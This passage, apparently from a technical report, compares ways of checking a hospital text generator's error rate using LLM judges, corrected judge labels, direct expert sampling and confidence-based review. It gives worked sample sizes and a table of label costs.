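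A small change in the judge's false alarm rate can invalidate the guarantee. In the worked example, the pass mark of 13.4% assumes a false alarm rate of 13.1%. If the rate were 9% on the new generator's output, a generator with about 6% errors would be expected to pass the test for a 5% limit. If it were 15%, a generator with no errors would be expected to fail.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reused rates can produce badly misleading estimates. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

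| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same $s$ and $f$ for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate $s$ and $f$ | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with the same judge error rates for every model made a wrong answer worse, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but gave an estimate of its lead that was about three times too large.

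The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. The difference between $s$ and $f$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, while GPT-4 had 0.66 on the RadFlag sentences. A better judge would reduce the problem but not remove it. In mathematics, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's rates did not clearly differ between them.

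Fiedler recommends measuring $s - f$ separately for each generator before sharing the rates. This is sensible, but it requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that adding calibration labels narrows the interval but does not test the assumption that the rates carry over, so a larger set of old labels cannot replace these measurements.

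### What the alternatives cost

The simplest alternative is to have experts check a random sample of the new generator's claims. If 59 claims contain no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. It could also check 181 claims and allow up to four errors. A generator with a 2% error rate would then pass about 70% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need 299 claims without an error. These counts assume the claims are independent.

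With GPT-4's rates and the best mix of labels, the test that uses a judge would need about 880 human labels to give the same 2% generator a 50% chance of passing. The hospital could reuse these labels to test other generators, but this would save work only after about five generators, and only if $s$ and $f$ stayed the same for each one.

A hospital deciding which sentences to flag, rather than whether to use a generator, can use clinicians' labels to set the threshold for flagging. For a 5% target, conformal risk control needs at least 19 labelled documents, and the earlier example used 99. At 31 sentences per visit note, 99 notes contain about 3,100 sentences. Labelling them at *VeriFact*'s seven minutes per claim would take about 360 hours, although comparing a note with one transcript should be faster than searching a whole patient record.

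Another option is to have the judge give each claim a confidence score and send only the least certain claims to a clinician. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that making such scores reliable can take few labels. On one set of paired answers, a panel of 104 judges needed 75 labels to reach a level of reliability that its five most accurate judges reached only with more than 300. Reviewing the doubtful claims takes clinicians more work, which grows with the amount of text. CARE flagged 14% of sentences in the visit notes, and at that rate clinicians would have to read 1,400 of every 10,000 sentences.

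This approach also misses errors in claims that the system scores confidently, such as the seven in the visit notes that GPT-5-mini scored as fully supported. The hospital also can't estimate the overall error rate from labels on doubtful claims alone, because those claims aren't a random sample. It would still need to check some of the claims scored confidently.

| Method | Expert labels needed | After a change of generator |
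|---|---|---|
| Check the generator's claims directly, 5% limit | 59 with no errors, or 181 with up to four | label new claims |
| Test with corrected judge labels, 5% limit | about 880 for a generator with 2% errors | reuse the labels if $s$ and $f$ still hold |
| Set a flagging threshold, 5% target | 19 documents with no failures, or 99 with up to four | label new documents |
| Send doubtful claims to experts | 1,400 per 10,000 claims, if 14% are doubtful | recheck the confidence scores |

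Changing the judge takes much less work than changing the generator, because the hospital can calculate the new judge's $s$ and $f$ on claims that experts have already labelled. If it tries several judges and picks the best, it should measure that judge again on a separate set of labelled claims, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

When the generator changes, someone has to label new text, and the original experts may no longer be available. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade models' answers to business problems, notes that adding newer models becomes steadily less feasible without repeating the whole study, and that a new group of experts would give somewhat different scores. A hospital that expects to update its generator every few months would therefore do better to reserve a few hours of clinicians' time for each update than to use all the available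 time on one large calibration set.
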